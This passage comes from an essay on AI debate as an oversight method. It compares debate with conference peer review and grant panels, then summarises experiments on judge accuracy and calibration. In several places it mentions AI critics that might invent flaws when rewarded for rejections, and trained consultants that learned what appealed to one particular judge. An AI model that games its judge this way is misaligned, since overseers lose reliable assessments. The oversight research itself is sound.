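Rejections become even less informative as the solutions improve. If training raises the share of correct solutions from 70% to 80% and the acceptance rates stay the same, 75% of the rejected solutions are correct. Percentages calculated at one stage of training will be wrong at the next, because both the critic's behaviour and the quality of the solutions will have changed.

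Kenton and colleagues' judge avoided most of this deterioration, but a high Matthews coefficient doesn't mean that solutions with six favourable votes out of eight are correct 75% of the time.

A foundation could see the same pattern over several years if it paid its second specialist for every rejection. Applicants who expected a hostile reading would prepare better proposals, but the officer would hear equally damning reports on all of them and turn down more and more good ones. She could use the hostile reader only to help applicants improve their drafts, and get advice on the final decision from someone else who is free to agree, as in Elasky and colleagues' experiments.

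## How peer review resembles a debate and where it differs

At a machine learning conference, a paper's author is the proposer, the reviewers are the critics, and the area chair is the judge. The author replies to the reviews in a rebuttal. Journals divide the work in much the same way. The people setting up the Alignment journal, a planned journal for AI alignment research, describe its action editors as "basically equivalent" to area chairs, because they moderate the discussion and usually decide what happens to a manuscript.

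Conferences also have a stage that most debates lack, in which the critics talk to one another. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) describes how this worked at ICML 2020. Authors had 12 days to write their rebuttals. The reviewers then read the rebuttal and one another's reviews, and discussed the paper with the area chair where the authors couldn't see. They were supposed either to agree or to narrow their disagreement to specific arguments that the area chair and program chairs could evaluate.

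### Judging a paper outside one's field

Suppose an area chair who works on robotics has to decide on a paper about optimisation theory, and she can't tell on her own whether the main theorem is right. One reviewer objects that the third lemma fails when a certain quantity is zero, and the author replies that an assumption on page 2 rules that case out. The area chair can check page 2. If the assumption is there, the objection fails, and if it isn't, the proof has a gap. The reviewer and the author have reduced a question she couldn't answer to one she can, much as the debaters counting primes reduced their dispute to a single number.

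Allen-Zhu and Xu (2025) generalise this into a ranking of tasks by difficulty. By the Alignment journal's summary, writing a paper is hardest, followed by reviewing one, auditing someone else's review, and arbitrating a discussion in which both sides have presented their arguments. Allen-Zhu and Xu use the ranking to argue that AI models could act as arbitrators, but it would apply equally to a human area chair. The journal's organisers see a resemblance to the complexity theory behind debate. They expect arbitration to work much better for factual disputes than for disputes about a paper's importance, which often depend on taste that people find hard to put into words.

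In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), people who scored the quality of the same review disagreed 28–32% of the time, about as often as NeurIPS reviewers disagree about papers. This suggests that assessing a review may not be much easier than assessing a paper. However, scoring a whole review is a broader task than ruling on one objection, and checking page 2 may still be easy.

Peer review therefore most resembles debate when the decision on a paper depends on a few specific objections that somebody can check. Even then, the other differences between the two affect what one can learn from the comparison.

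### Reviewers who have no side to defend

Reviewers give their own opinion of a paper, so the fact that a review is hostile is itself evidence against the paper. The same isn't true of an attack from a debater who was assigned to make it. In this respect, peer review is a poor guide to debate with assigned sides, but a good guide to the arrangement that Elasky and colleagues tested, in which the critic may agree with the proposer.

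Reviewers may also all agree, which leaves the area chair with only one side of the argument. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports on an experiment in which NeurIPS had two separate committees review each of 882 papers. For 24 of them, one committee unanimously favoured acceptance and the other unanimously favoured rejection. Neither area chair could tell from their own reviewers that the decision was controversial. A debate would have given each of them the opposing case. This is another way in which peer review is a worse guide to debate, but here the difference favours debate.

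Conferences don't reward reviewers for getting a paper accepted or rejected. NeurIPS, for example, did not pay its reviewers in 2021. Reviewers therefore have less reason to exaggerate than the critics in the training experiments, but they also have less reason to search for flaws. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked area chairs about papers on which the two committees had disagreed, some described an incorrect proof, a methodological flaw or very similar earlier work that one committee had found and the other had missed. A critic rewarded for every rejection might have found more of these problems, and might also have invented some. Peer review can't show whether opposed advocates would do either, because reviewers don't have that incentive.

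Some funding schemes give reviewers a stake in the outcome. *Applicants as reviewers* describes a foundation that had applicants assess one another's proposals, alongside a conventional panel. An applicant who marked down a rival might have improved their own chances. Each proposal received about ten reviews, and the foundation discarded the highest and lowest scores before averaging the rest, so one hostile rival could have little effect on the average. A debate judge who hears only one opponent cannot limit that opponent's influence in this way.

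At a conference, the author is normally the only person with a direct interest in the verdict, and authors behave like advocates. In 2021, NeurIPS asked authors to estimate the probability that their papers would be accepted. The median estimate was about 70%, but the conference accepted about 26% of submissions. This resembles the overconfidence Prasad and Nguyen found in AI debaters, and an area chair would learn little from an author's confidence.

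Authors also put their effort where they expected it to help. In the two-committee experiment, they received two sets of reviews with instructions to answer each independently, but some told the organisers that they would write a detailed response only to the more favourable set. In 50 cases, the authors commented only on the copy with the higher average score. So peer review is a fairly good guide to how a proposer will behave in a debate, but a much weaker guide to how a partisan critic will.

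### Judges who know less than the reviewers

An area chair may know as much about the subject as the reviewers do, and can always read the paper. In 2021, NeurIPS let area chairs make recommendations that the reviews didn't clearly support, as long as they justified them. Most debate experiments use weaker or less informed judges, and Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped a strong judge much less than a weak one. So if reviewers added little to a knowledgeable area chair's decisions, that wouldn't show that critics add little to a weak judge's. The gap in knowledge between area chairs and reviewers varies, because few area chairs are experts on all of the 13 or so papers they handle.

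Some members of grant panels are in a position closer to that of a debate judge. At the US National Institutes of Health, three panel members read each application in advance and present their assessments. The whole panel then scores the application, including members who may not have read it.

*Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* (Gallo, Schmaling and colleagues, 2020) analysed survey responses from 671 people who had recently served on panels for various funders. Of these, 79% thought the discussions were sufficient for members without an assigned role to give well-informed scores. One respondent disagreed: "I think people just decide which of the assigned reviewers they like more". The survey's response rate was 9.4%, and people may not be good judges of how well informed they are.

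*Peer Review of Grant Applications*, which includes observations of committees that fund hospital research in France, gives the sceptic some support. Committees usually accepted a reviewer's opinion when the presentation was clear and well reasoned, and tended to have a longer discussion when it was hesitant or inconsistent. This may show that advocacy rewards persuasion. But people who understand a proposal well also tend to explain it clearly, and observation alone can't separate the two explanations.

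The last difference is that a conference has a limited number of places. An area chair may have to reject a paper in which nobody has found a serious flaw because other papers look better. In a debate about whether a program works, the correct answer doesn't depend on how many other programs work. Disagreement between committees therefore makes human judges look less reliable than they might be on a factual question. For the grant officer, though, the limit makes the conference a better model, because her foundation can't fund every sound project either.

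### Champions and detractors

Some conferences have organised their meetings in a way that is much closer to a debate. Nierstrasz (2000), in *Identify the Champion*, describes a practice that several software conferences used in the late 1990s. Their program committees typically met for a day or two to choose a few dozen papers from up to 200. Nierstrasz thought that ratings such as "strong accept" meant different things to different people, so reviewers instead graded a paper by what they intended to do at the meeting:

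- A: champion the paper.
- B: support it without championing it.
- C: consider it weak, but not fight strongly against it.
- D: argue for rejection.

The chair then groups the papers by their highest and lowest grades, without averaging. If an A counts as 4 points, a B as 3 and a D as 1, a paper graded A, A and D and a paper with three Bs both average 3. Nierstrasz would have the committee debate the first paper's merits, because it has both champions and a detractor. For the second, the committee would ask whether any of its lukewarm supporters would champion it. If nobody would, the committee can quickly reject the paper.

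At the meeting, a champion introduces the paper and gives the reasons for accepting it. Any detractors reply, and then the other committee members can join in. Nierstrasz compares the champions and detractors to the defence and prosecution in a trial, and the other members to the jury. Most of those members will not have reviewed the paper, because each member reviews only a fraction of the submissions.

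This is probably as close as peer review comes to a debate between two advocates, but the champions and detractors choose their sides after reading the paper, and Nierstrasz reports that one side frequently convinces the other. A debater in a zero-sum game who admitted to being convinced would lose. If the committee can't reach a consensus, the champions and detractors vote alongside the jury, which would make little sense if they were rewarded for winning.

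The practice also puts the burden of proof on the paper's supporters. A paper can fail because nobody cares enough to defend it, even if nobody has found a mistake. That is reasonable for a committee with 150 submissions and 25 places, but it would be a strange way to decide whether a proof is correct. A paper's fate also depends on how good its champion is. Nierstrasz warns that unprepared champions may give way under criticism, and that champions who aren't experts typically back down when an expert disagrees. The chair should therefore identify the champions at least a week before the meeting, warn them to prepare, and ask for an extra review if the only champion isn't an expert.

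Dick Kemmerer used a version with six grades when he chaired the program committee of a large software engineering conference in 1998. His committee accepted all the papers in the top group after little discussion, rejected those in the bottom group without discussing them, and spent most of its time on the rest. His account suggests that the method directs attention to controversial papers, but it doesn't show that the committee chose better papers than it would have from average scores.

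### Sending the same paper to two committees

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the NeurIPS program chairs in 2014, wanted to know how much a paper's acceptance depended on who reviewed it. They had two committees independently review about 10% of the submissions. The 2021 program chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale, without telling the reviewers or area chairs. In both years, authors whose papers were reviewed twice knew about the experiment and had to write two rebuttals.

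| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that both committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected if both had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | about half | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The committees did better than chance, but not by much. The 23% and the 51% in the 2021 results are based on the same 203 disagreements. The overall rate, 23%, is lower because the two committees both rejected most of the weaker papers, which greatly outnumbered the ones they accepted.

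The 2021 total also includes 118 papers that the authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. Beygelzimer and colleagues count these as agreements, which is reasonable because authors are more likely to withdraw a paper with bad reviews. Without the withdrawn papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of the papers.

An area chair could use these figures to make a calibrated forecast of another committee's decision. In 2021, a paper accepted by the area chair's own committee had about a 49% chance of being accepted by another, compared with about 15% for a paper it rejected. Acceptance at a leading conference is therefore not near-certain proof of quality, since a second committee might well have rejected the same paper.

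The two committees disagreed more when they had to be more selective. NeurIPS gives a few papers an oral or "spotlight" presentation as a mark of distinction. The committees recommended 29 and 25 papers for these presentations but agreed on only three, which is just 8% less disagreement than random choice would have produced. Choosing these papers involves guessing what will interest a broad audience, so it may be more subjective than ordinary acceptance. A foundation that tries to pick the best 3% of its applications might have the same difficulty.

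Many of the disagreements were about borderline papers. In 2021, area chairs could mark a recommendation as one that might go either way. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted such near misses as agreement, disagreement fell from 23.0% to 16.0%. They also showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews of papers the committees had disagreed on. In 48% of the responses, the chairs described the paper as borderline, with no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% did they think the other committee had been right. The chairs responded about fewer than half of the 203 papers, and those who did may have been more conscientious than the rest.

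Few of the split decisions were due to a specific, decisive error. NeurIPS had promised to accept a paper if either committee wanted it, unless the other found a fatal flaw, such as an error in a major result that the authors couldn't easily fix. It rejected only four of the 203 papers for such a flaw. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, and NeurIPS eventually accepted both papers. Most split decisions were therefore unlike the dispute about the third lemma, which an area chair could settle by checking page 2.

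Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, trace much of the inconsistency to differences of opinion among reviewers. They divide each score into three parts:

score = shared view of the paper + reviewer's general leniency + reviewer's own opinion of this paper

The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Leniency, which conferences correct for when they "calibrate" reviewers, made up only about 9% of the total. About half of the remaining variance was opinion that the other reviewers did not share. Correcting for leniency would therefore have left most of the disagreement in place.

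The rebuttals and discussions did little to bring the committees into agreement either. In 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 when authors first saw the reviews and 0.586 at the end of the process. It would probably have risen more if the arguments had resolved many factual disputes. But the authors' uneven effort may have kept some pairs of committees from agreeing, and a rebuttal cannot settle how interesting a paper is.

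### What agreement shows about correctness

Suppose that every paper has a correct verdict. When two committees disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so the 203 disagreements in 2021 imply at least 203 wrong verdicts out of 1,764, an average error rate of at least 11.5%. If both committees made mistakes equally often and independently, the rate would be about 13%.

The experiment gives no useful upper limit on the proportion of wrong verdicts, because both committees can make the same mistake. If both disliked an unfashionable method and rejected the same 100 good papers that used it, they would still disagree on 23.0% of all papers, but the proportion of wrong verdicts would rise to about 23%. In a simpler example from Cortes and Lawrence, two committees that accepted papers according to the number of references would agree perfectly, but their decisions would be worthless.

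Cortes and Lawrence suggest that some inconsistency between committees can be good. If committees are bound to make mistakes, it may be better for them to make different ones, so that the same kind of paper isn't rejected every time. An author can submit a rejected paper elsewhere, but this won't help if every committee has the same prejudice.

Some papers may also have no correct verdict. NeurIPS co-authors disagreed about a third of the time on which of their joint papers was better, although they presumably knew the work well. When a borderline paper competes for a limited number of places, there may be no correct decision. Debate experiments usually use questions with known answers, so they can reveal errors that judges share. There are no known correct verdicts for the NeurIPS papers, and later citations are at best a rough substitute.

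### Whether the first speaker sways the discussion

The experiment by Liu and colleagues left open whether speaking first gives a debater an advantage. Stelmakh and colleagues tested the effect of speaking order more directly in a randomised trial at ICML 2020. They selected 1,544 papers that were likely to be borderline and whose reviewers had given different scores. For 755 papers, they asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion and later asked the least favourable one to contribute. For the other 789, they reversed the order. The reviewer asked to open had two days before the others heard that the discussion was open.

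The most favourable reviewer opened 53% of the discussions when asked to begin and 9% when the unfavourable reviewer was asked instead, a large enough gap to test the idea. The area chairs and program chairs accepted 21% of the papers in the first group and 25% in the second. If the first speaker swayed the others, the first group should have had the higher acceptance rate. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 8 points lower to 1 point higher in the first group. Speaking first could have a somewhat larger effect than these figures suggest, because many reviewers did not follow the requests.

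The discussion still brought the reviewers' scores for each paper closer together, though the average score hardly changed. Favourable reviewers who opened the discussion lowered their scores towards the others', and unfavourable ones raised theirs.

One reason this result may not apply to debate is that the reviewers had already read the paper and written their own reviews before anyone opened the discussion. A judge who knows nothing about a question until the first debater speaks may be easier to sway. The trial can't show whether writing a review in advance made the reviewers harder to sway, because every reviewer had done so.

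The discussions were also short, averaging a little over four messages per paper. The least favourable reviewer joined in about 85% of the time and the most favourable one 79%. At NeurIPS in 2016, reviewers posted a message on only 30% of the papers assigned to them. An area chair can't infer much from a reviewer's failure to answer an objection if the reviewer may not have logged in. In most debate experiments, both sides have to reply, so silence on a point is more informative.

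### How discussion affects grant panels

Funders bring panels together partly because they hope discussion will correct individual reviewers' mistakes. Obrecht, Tibelius and D'Aloisio (2007), in *Examining the value added by committee discussion in the review of applications*, tested this on applications for research fellowships. Two committee members scored each application before the meeting, using weighted criteria and a detailed guide. They then presented their reviews and took questions, and every committee member gave a score. Obrecht and colleagues concluded that the discussion and extra scores made the process no fairer or more effective than using the pre-meeting scores.

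Mikael Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) randomly divided 30 reviewers between two panels and gave both the same 65 applications for health research in Finland. Discussion did not make the assessments more reliable. According to *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, the reliability of the reviewers' scores in that study was about 0.23, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

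Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, found that discussion can even increase disagreement between panels. They recruited 42 experienced NIH reviewers, divided them into four panels, and gave the panels cancer research applications from a pool of 25. Following the usual NIH procedure, each panel discussed only the half that its assigned reviewers had scored best. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

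| | Assigned reviewers before the meeting | Assigned reviewers after discussion | Whole panel after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement within a panel | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Agreement between panels | 0.23 | 0.10 | −0.05 |

Reviewers agreed much more with the other members of their own panel after discussion, but the panels agreed less with one another. Pier and colleagues had expected discussion to bring the panels closer. The evidence for less agreement between panels is weaker than the evidence for more agreement within them, because it comes from only 12 applications that two or more panels discussed. On those applications, the average spread between panels grew from 0.7 to 1.3 points on a nine-point scale, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051).

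One application shows how this can happen. Before the meetings, its assigned reviewers in two of the panels gave it the same average score, 3.0, on a scale where 1 is best. One panel kept it at 3.0. In the other, all three reviewers moved to 4 during the discussion. The chair then remarked that 4 was a very favourable score for an application with such serious problems, and all three changed to 5, which also became the panel's average. Pier and colleagues think that exchanges like this lead each panel to form its own understanding of the scores. The members then agree partly because they share an interpretation of the scale that other panels don't.

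Stelmakh and colleagues describe a similar result from an experiment by Hofer and colleagues (2000) on doctors' reviews of the quality of medical care. Discussion made the two doctors in each pair agree more with each other, but not with doctors in other pairs.

The European Union's Marie Curie research grants may be an exception. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports that reviewers' independent scores agreed closely with one another and with the score they settled on after meeting. The high quality of the proposals may partly explain this agreement. But the comparison uses the same small group before and after its meeting, so it can't show whether another group would have reached the same score after its own discussion.

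Even identical reviews can lead to different decisions. In *Exploring the potential role of community engagement*, two panels discussed the same four proposals after receiving the same scores and comments from earlier reviewers. They interpreted the strengths and weaknesses differently and reached different scoring decisions on all four. One panel had only scientists and the other also included community members, which may explain the difference. Four proposals is a very small sample, but the study is relevant to debate because the judges differed while the written criticisms stayed the same.

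These results matter to the grant officer if her two specialists talk to each other before they report. Suppose that half of all projects are good and each specialist is right 80% of the time. If both recommend a project independently, the chance that it is good is 94%. If one has simply adopted the other's opinion, she learns no more from their agreement than from a single recommendation, and the chance is still 80%. If she doesn't know that they talked, she will be overconfident.

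### Writing a report before reading anyone else's

Conferences and journals reduce this problem by collecting each reviewer's report before showing them the others. The organisers of the Alignment journal plan to apply the same rule to AI-written reports. They may buy one for each manuscript, for about $30, and expect to show it to reviewers only after the reviewers have submitted their own initial reports, because they fear that reviewers would otherwise anchor on the AI's view.

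The organisers have reviewers write their own reports before they see the AI report. They accept that this could waste some of the reviewers' time, since the AI report may raise a problem that the reviewers would have wanted to address from the start. The AI also can't direct their first reading towards a flaw they would have missed. But reviewers can still change their minds after reading the AI report, and the editor can see what they thought before it could influence them.

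The rule might matter less where AI reviews have little influence. AAAI, another large AI conference, attached a clearly labelled AI review, without a score or recommendation, to each of its 22,977 fully reviewed submissions for 2026. According to the Alignment journal's summary of a follow-up survey, 46.6% of reviewers thought the AI had caught problems that people would struggle to find, but only 13.8% reported that it had changed their evaluation. Some respondents worried about anchoring, and people often don't notice when something has influenced them.

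The grant officer could write down her estimate before opening either specialist's report, as Carro and colleagues' judges did before each debate. She could then see how much the arguments changed her estimate and, over many projects, whether they brought it closer to the right answer.

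## Whether judges are more accurate and better calibrated after hearing both sides

Supporters of debate expect the grant officer's estimates to improve after she hears both specialists. Critics expect her to side with whoever argued better and to become more confident in her judgement. Her accuracy and calibration could change separately, and many studies have measured only one.

### Arguing against oneself

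Some of the evidence on calibration comes from people who heard no advocates and had to think of the opposing case themselves. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. People are usually overconfident on such questions. In earlier studies, they were right about 75% of the time when they said they were 90% sure, and about 80% of the time when they said they were certain.

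In the first experiment, 68 people answered ten questions in the ordinary way. They answered another ten after writing down every reason they could think of for and against each answer, which took about three minutes per question. Their confidence then matched their accuracy much more closely, and most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers in which they were at least 90% confident.

In the second experiment, 200 people chose an answer and then wrote down the best reason for it, the best reason against it, or one of each. Writing a reason for the answer had no effect. Writing a reason against it improved calibration but changed the share of right answers only slightly. Writing one of each produced a small improvement that could have been due to chance.

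That last result suggests that a balanced pair of arguments may not calibrate a judge. But Koriat and colleagues noticed that people who wrote both reasons often gave an opposing one that merely qualified the supporting one. Many found it hard to argue against themselves. The researchers had to exclude 11 of the 66 people asked only for an opposing reason, because they wrote mostly supporting ones. A specialist whose job is to oppose the project should produce a stronger objection.

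In the first experiment, people's confidence rose with the strength of their first reason for the chosen answer (a correlation of 0.66) but was unrelated to the strength of their first reason for the rejected answer (0.00). Koriat and colleagues think that looking for opposing reasons lowers confidence in general, but that people still use the supporting reasons to decide which answers they feel surest about. If the grant officer responded this way, she might lower all her 80% estimates to 65%. That would improve her calibration if she had been too optimistic, but she would be no better at telling good projects from bad ones.

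*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) measured bias rather than accuracy or calibration. In one experiment people assessed new evidence on social issues, and in the other they tested their impressions of someone's personality. Asking them to consider the opposite reduced bias more than asking them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. So did materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable, which are closer to what an opposing advocate provides.

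*Known Unknowns* (2015) lists considering the alternative and appointing a devil's advocate as two ways to reduce overconfidence. Neither is certain to work. *Insightful or Wishful* (2010) reports that asking some lawyers to think of reasons why they might not achieve their goals in a case did not improve the calibration of their predictions about the outcome.

Reading more can make calibration worse. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes a 1965 experiment by Stuart Oskamp, whose participants read a case study in several parts. They became more confident with each part, but not significantly more accurate, and by the end more than 90% of them were overconfident. Two long reports from specialists could also make the grant officer overconfident if they contain little that helps her decide.

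### Debates about a story the judge has not read

The first experiments on debate itself were discouraging. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that neither one-turn nor two-turn debates helped people answer hard reading-comprehension questions.

Michael and his colleagues at New York University got a better result in 2023 with longer and more interactive debates. They hired half of the university's debate team to argue about short stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words. The judges had not read the stories, but the debaters could show them quotations the judges knew were genuine. In his 2024 talk, Michael reported that judges were better calibrated and significantly more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy.

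Akbir Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2024 with AI debaters. Human judges were again more accurate after debate, reaching 88% in one setting, and Michael describes them as reasonably calibrated, or at least not overconfident. As the debaters became better at winning, an AI judge became more accurate. Consultancy showed the opposite trend, but the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, so it would nearly always be wrong when the consultant was.

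Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks the same year, adding mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Their AI judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on every kind of task. Debate clearly improved on the judges' unaided answers only when the debaters could see an article that the judge couldn't, and it made little or no difference on the other tasks. Even then, judges were no more accurate after debate than when they were given the article.

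In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen and colleagues then separated the possible reasons for debate's advantage by comparing debate with three forms of consultancy on the short-story task.

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, right half the time | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, in separate sessions, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
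| Both consultants' cases together | 75% |
| A debate, in which each side could answer the other | 77% |

Averaging helps because it cancels out a judge's tendency to believe whoever is speaking. Suppose a judge gives answer A an 80% chance after hearing the consultant for A, and answer B a 70% chance after hearing the consultant for B. The second verdict implies a 30% chance for A, so the average is 55%. This favours A only slightly, which is reasonable when both cases sounded convincing.

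Seven of the nine points that separate debate from ordinary consultancy therefore came from hearing both cases, without either side answering the other. One-turn debates, which allowed no rebuttal, were also as useful to the judge as two-turn debates. Refutation added very little in this experiment, although Irving, Christiano and Amodei expected it to account for much of debate's benefit. The grant officer's two specialists, who wrote their pages separately, might already be giving her most of the benefit of a debate.

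Having an opponent mattered more after training. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 points as the debaters learned to win, but training consultants to persuade the judge had no clear effect on accuracy. Trained debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the story as before training, while trained consultants quoted less, and nearly all the quotations in their second speeches repeated those in their first. The consultants also seem to have learned what appealed to one particular judge, because their success with that judge predicted their success with another judge model much less well than debaters' success did.

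Arnesen and colleagues also wanted a calibrated judge, and they trained GPT-4-Turbo to get one. Before training, the model was overconfident when it stated probabilities and agreed with the consultant 72% of the time. They trained it on human verdicts from the two earlier studies and measured its confidence by the probabilities it gave to each debater's name. Its better calibration is due more to that training than to the debates.

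### Why the hidden text matters

A judge who hasn't read the story can only guess between two plausible answers, so every genuine quotation provides new information. The debaters can select quotations but cannot invent them, much like the parties in Milgrom and Roberts's model. If one debater quotes a line out of context, the other can quote the surrounding text.

When the judge can already see the whole problem, the advocates can add only reasoning, which a weak judge has trouble checking. A mathematical argument may contain a false step, and there is no guarantee that anyone has checked that step against the source. Elasky and colleagues did find gains on such problems, but only where the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions.

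A research proposal involves both situations. The specialist who opposes the grant might tell the officer that three earlier attempts at the same method failed. If the officer can look up those attempts, she is in much the same position as a judge reading quotations from a hidden story. If the specialist instead says that the statistical method is unsuitable, the officer has to assess an argument she may not understand. The hidden-text experiments are a better guide to how well she would judge the first objection than the second.

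### When judges already have an opinion

People are more likely to have strong views about a research field than about a short story they haven't read. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. From a pool of 650 people, they chose 34 judges with mainstream views about the disease and 34 who were sceptical of those views. Each judged several claims, for a total of 448 debates and 448 consultancies. GPT-4o played the advocates, who could cite sources, and the judges could ask questions.

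| Judges | Accuracy before → after debate | Accuracy before → after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Rahman and colleagues describe the benefit of debate as greatest for people with mainstream views, at 15.2 points, which is the difference between their accuracy after debate and after consultancy. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The gap is so large for the mainstream group because consultancy made them less accurate. In nearly a quarter of their consultancies, the judge abandoned a right answer for a wrong one.

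Rahman and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Judges were overconfident in both cases, especially when their confidence was above 80%. Part of the improvement comes from judges giving more right answers. Someone who is right 70% of the time and always says 70% scores 0.21, while someone who is right 60% of the time and always says 60% scores 0.24. This 0.03 difference is less than a third of the gap between debate and consultancy, so most of the gap comes from confidence that better matched the facts.

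By the same calculation, the debate judges would have scored better if they had stated 70% confidence in every verdict. Their overconfidence more than cancelled out any benefit from knowing which of their answers were most likely to be right. Their actual score was only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%.

### 507 people and one debate each

In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, a person who had judged several debates might have learned how to approach the next one. Carro and colleagues avoided this by having each participant judge only one debate. Their study, from October 2026, also used topics that most people know little about.

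The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft, mirror-image molecules and quantum computers, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the government paid for exploratory research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable.

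Participants first said whether they thought the development existed. The researchers used these answers to balance the groups, so that roughly half of each group held a false belief about the general subject. Participants then judged the two specific statements before and after either reading a debate or questioning a consultant. Claude Opus 4.5 played every advocate and had no information about what the participant believed. About 690 people took part, and the researchers kept 507 decisions after removing people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly.

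Of the 92 people in the main debate group, 41.3% were right before the debate and 57.6% after it, a statistically significant improvement. Nineteen moved from the wrong answer to the right one, and four moved the other way. Among the 80 people who questioned a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The 16-point gain from debate is probably an overestimate, because this group started well below the 50% expected from guessing. If that low score was partly bad luck, the group's accuracy would have risen somewhat on a second attempt even without a debate. Two other groups also read a debate and gave a verdict before discussing it with others. Combining all three groups gives a larger sample with a more typical starting accuracy.

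| | People | Accuracy before → after | Average confidence before → after | Confidence minus accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main debate group | 92 | 41.3% → 57.6% | 58.2 → 67.9 | 17 → 10 points |
| All three debate groups | 324 | 48.5% → 58.6% | 59.2 → 68.1 | 11 → 9 points |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% → 48.8% | 57.4 → 73.4 | 6 → 25 points |

In the combined sample, 58 people corrected a wrong answer and 25 gave up a right one. The 10-point gain is still worthwhile and very unlikely to be due to chance. It is less certain that debate beat consultancy, because Carro and colleagues compare each group with its own starting point, and 80 people are too few to establish that the final accuracies of 58.6% and 48.8% really differ.

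The results on calibration were mixed. After a debate, people were about 9 points more confident and about 10 points more accurate, so they were about as overconfident as before. After a consultancy, they were 16 points more confident but no more accurate. These comparisons of confidence with accuracy are rough, because a rating of 0 meant "not at all confident" and someone who was guessing could reasonably have chosen a number well below 50. But this problem affects both protocols, so it can't explain why confidence rose so much more after consultancy.

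Judges who were more confident after a debate were more often right. In a sample that combined the main debate group with people who went on to deliberate, 61.3% of all answers were right, compared with 74.0% among people whose confidence was 75 or more. Among those at 85 or more, who were 27.6% of the sample, 75.0% were right, so these judges were still overconfident. Liu and colleagues found no such pattern with their detective stories, perhaps because their participants were close to guessing and had less basis for confidence.

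Most of the gain came from people with a false general belief. In the main group, their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy among people with a true general belief rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Those with a false belief had more room to improve, and neither change was statistically significant on its own.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether people could apply what they learned from a debate to a different question about the same development. Another 89 participants took part. For example, someone who had read a debate about 1970s aviation policy might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Participants were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as people who answered the question debated. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the result wasn't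 significantly better than guessing.

The researchers wrote the statements from reliable sources but did not have specialists check them. At least one general statement that they count as true, that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, is debatable. A debate that moved a careful judge towards a more accurate view of that subject could therefore count as a failure.

### AI judges in the same debates

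The same debates gave AI judges much less consistent help. The following figures are for models that received no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% (significant) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
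| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% (significant) |

The larger models already got most of the answers right without debate, so it had little room to improve their accuracy and much more room to reduce it. The small models did badly largely because they favoured whichever argument came first. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the true side came first and 42.4% when it came second. Gemma was right 67.7% and 27.3% of the time, respectively. The researchers showed every debate in both orders. If they had used only one, debate could have seemed much more or much less helpful than it was.

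To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, Carro and colleagues also told some models to hold a true or false view of the general subject. With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, debate tended to strengthen the assigned view, raising accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when that view was true and lowering it from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its view more readily, and its accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% when it was assigned the false view.

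In the tests with several Claude judges, the models were about 10 points more confident in answers that agreed with their assigned view, but only 3.5 points more confident in answers that were correct. A model assigned a false view was therefore less confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

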